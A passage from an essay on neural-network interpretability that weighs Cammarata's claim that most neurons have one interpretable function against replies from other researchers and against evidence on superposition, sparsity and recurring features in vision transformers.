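A figure such as 99 percent depends on what counts as one thing, as Cammarata acknowledges for the language model Qwen3-32B. From preliminary audits, he estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main function, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. The estimate changes with the threshold for counting weak activations. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines and other voyages. He advises readers to treat any single score as a rough indication.

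The image results also seem to conflict with the experiments on people. Leiphone gives the same figure, over 99 percent, for the last layer of ConvNeXt. Yet in the Tübingen tests of 2023, people predicted the activations of ConvNeXt's units less well than those of units in InceptionV1. Both results could be correct, because the Tübingen participants had only a few seconds and a few reference images, and the units they saw came from more than one layer. But the study by Colin's team showed that finding a neuron easy to interpret is not the same as predicting its responses. The Tübingen task would be a fair test for the improved InceptionV1.

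### Replies to the essay

The essay drew both enthusiasm and doubt. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarizes the reactions that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the thesis little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, now at the Alignment Research Center, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of what happens inside the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata said some readers had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

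Most of the work that followed concerns language models, where the practical stakes are higher. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper co-written by Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The team switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations in the model's specialized blocks, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, however, and the team accepts that some neurons are polysemantic.

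inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that the sparsity figure comes from one model. The post applies the same limit on prediction error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons needed grows about twentyfold. Even if every neuron were easy to describe, a person would have far more of them to follow in a large model.

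*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) provides the best support for Cammarata. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to a language model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron adds the name "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the Gospel writer, so its inputs look unrelated but its effect is the same. If unrelated features shared a neuron, it should often add something for both at once and leave other neurons to cancel the unwanted part. They found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of the sampled cases or fewer.

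Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, every layer reads from and adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream, while the neurons are inside the layers. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need to save space is greater, but not in the neurons, where it would cause too much interference.

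This compromise doesn't apply neatly to InceptionV1, which has no residual stream. Each layer has to compute new features and also pass on whatever later layers use. That might make InceptionV1's neurons more crowded than those of a newer network, which would fit Cammarata's view that the architecture was at fault.

### Which features recur elsewhere

Vision transformers cut an image into square patches, which makes them a harder test of universality than the convolutional networks in which the *Zoom In* team found curve detectors. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* describes 6,600 features found with sparse autoencoders in three vision transformers, namely CLIP, DINOv2 and one trained on labels. People annotated 200 features in every layer.

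The team found features for edges, curves and coarse textures. In the second layer of the network trained on labels, the team measured how curve features responded to curves at different angles, using the same kind of test as *Curve Detectors*. Each feature responded consistently to one angle, and together they covered the full circle, as in InceptionV1. In later layers, the features progressed from colors and lines to parts of objects, and one responded to the foreheads of many different animals.

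Other features are specific to the architecture. The transformers have detectors for particular rows, columns or patches of the image, because they receive each patch's position. One early feature detects L-shaped corners only if they fit inside a single patch. InceptionV1 doesn't divide the image into patches, and it applies the same detectors everywhere.

The transformer features were also directions from an autoencoder, not neurons. In blind ratings, the researchers and 16 people outside the field judged these features more interpretable than neurons in every layer. This seems to contradict Cammarata, who, according to Leiphone, found that autoencoder features respond to a range of things several times broader than neurons do. But the autoencoders in the transformer study worked on the residual stream, where Linsefors expects superposition too.

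The evidence for later layers is much weaker. Two networks can both have features for parts of animals without dividing animals up in the same way, and Cammarata's retrained networks suggest that even networks of the same design divide cars up differently when they differ in size. The jumbled last layer that helped make superposition convincing did not recur once he had improved the architecture.
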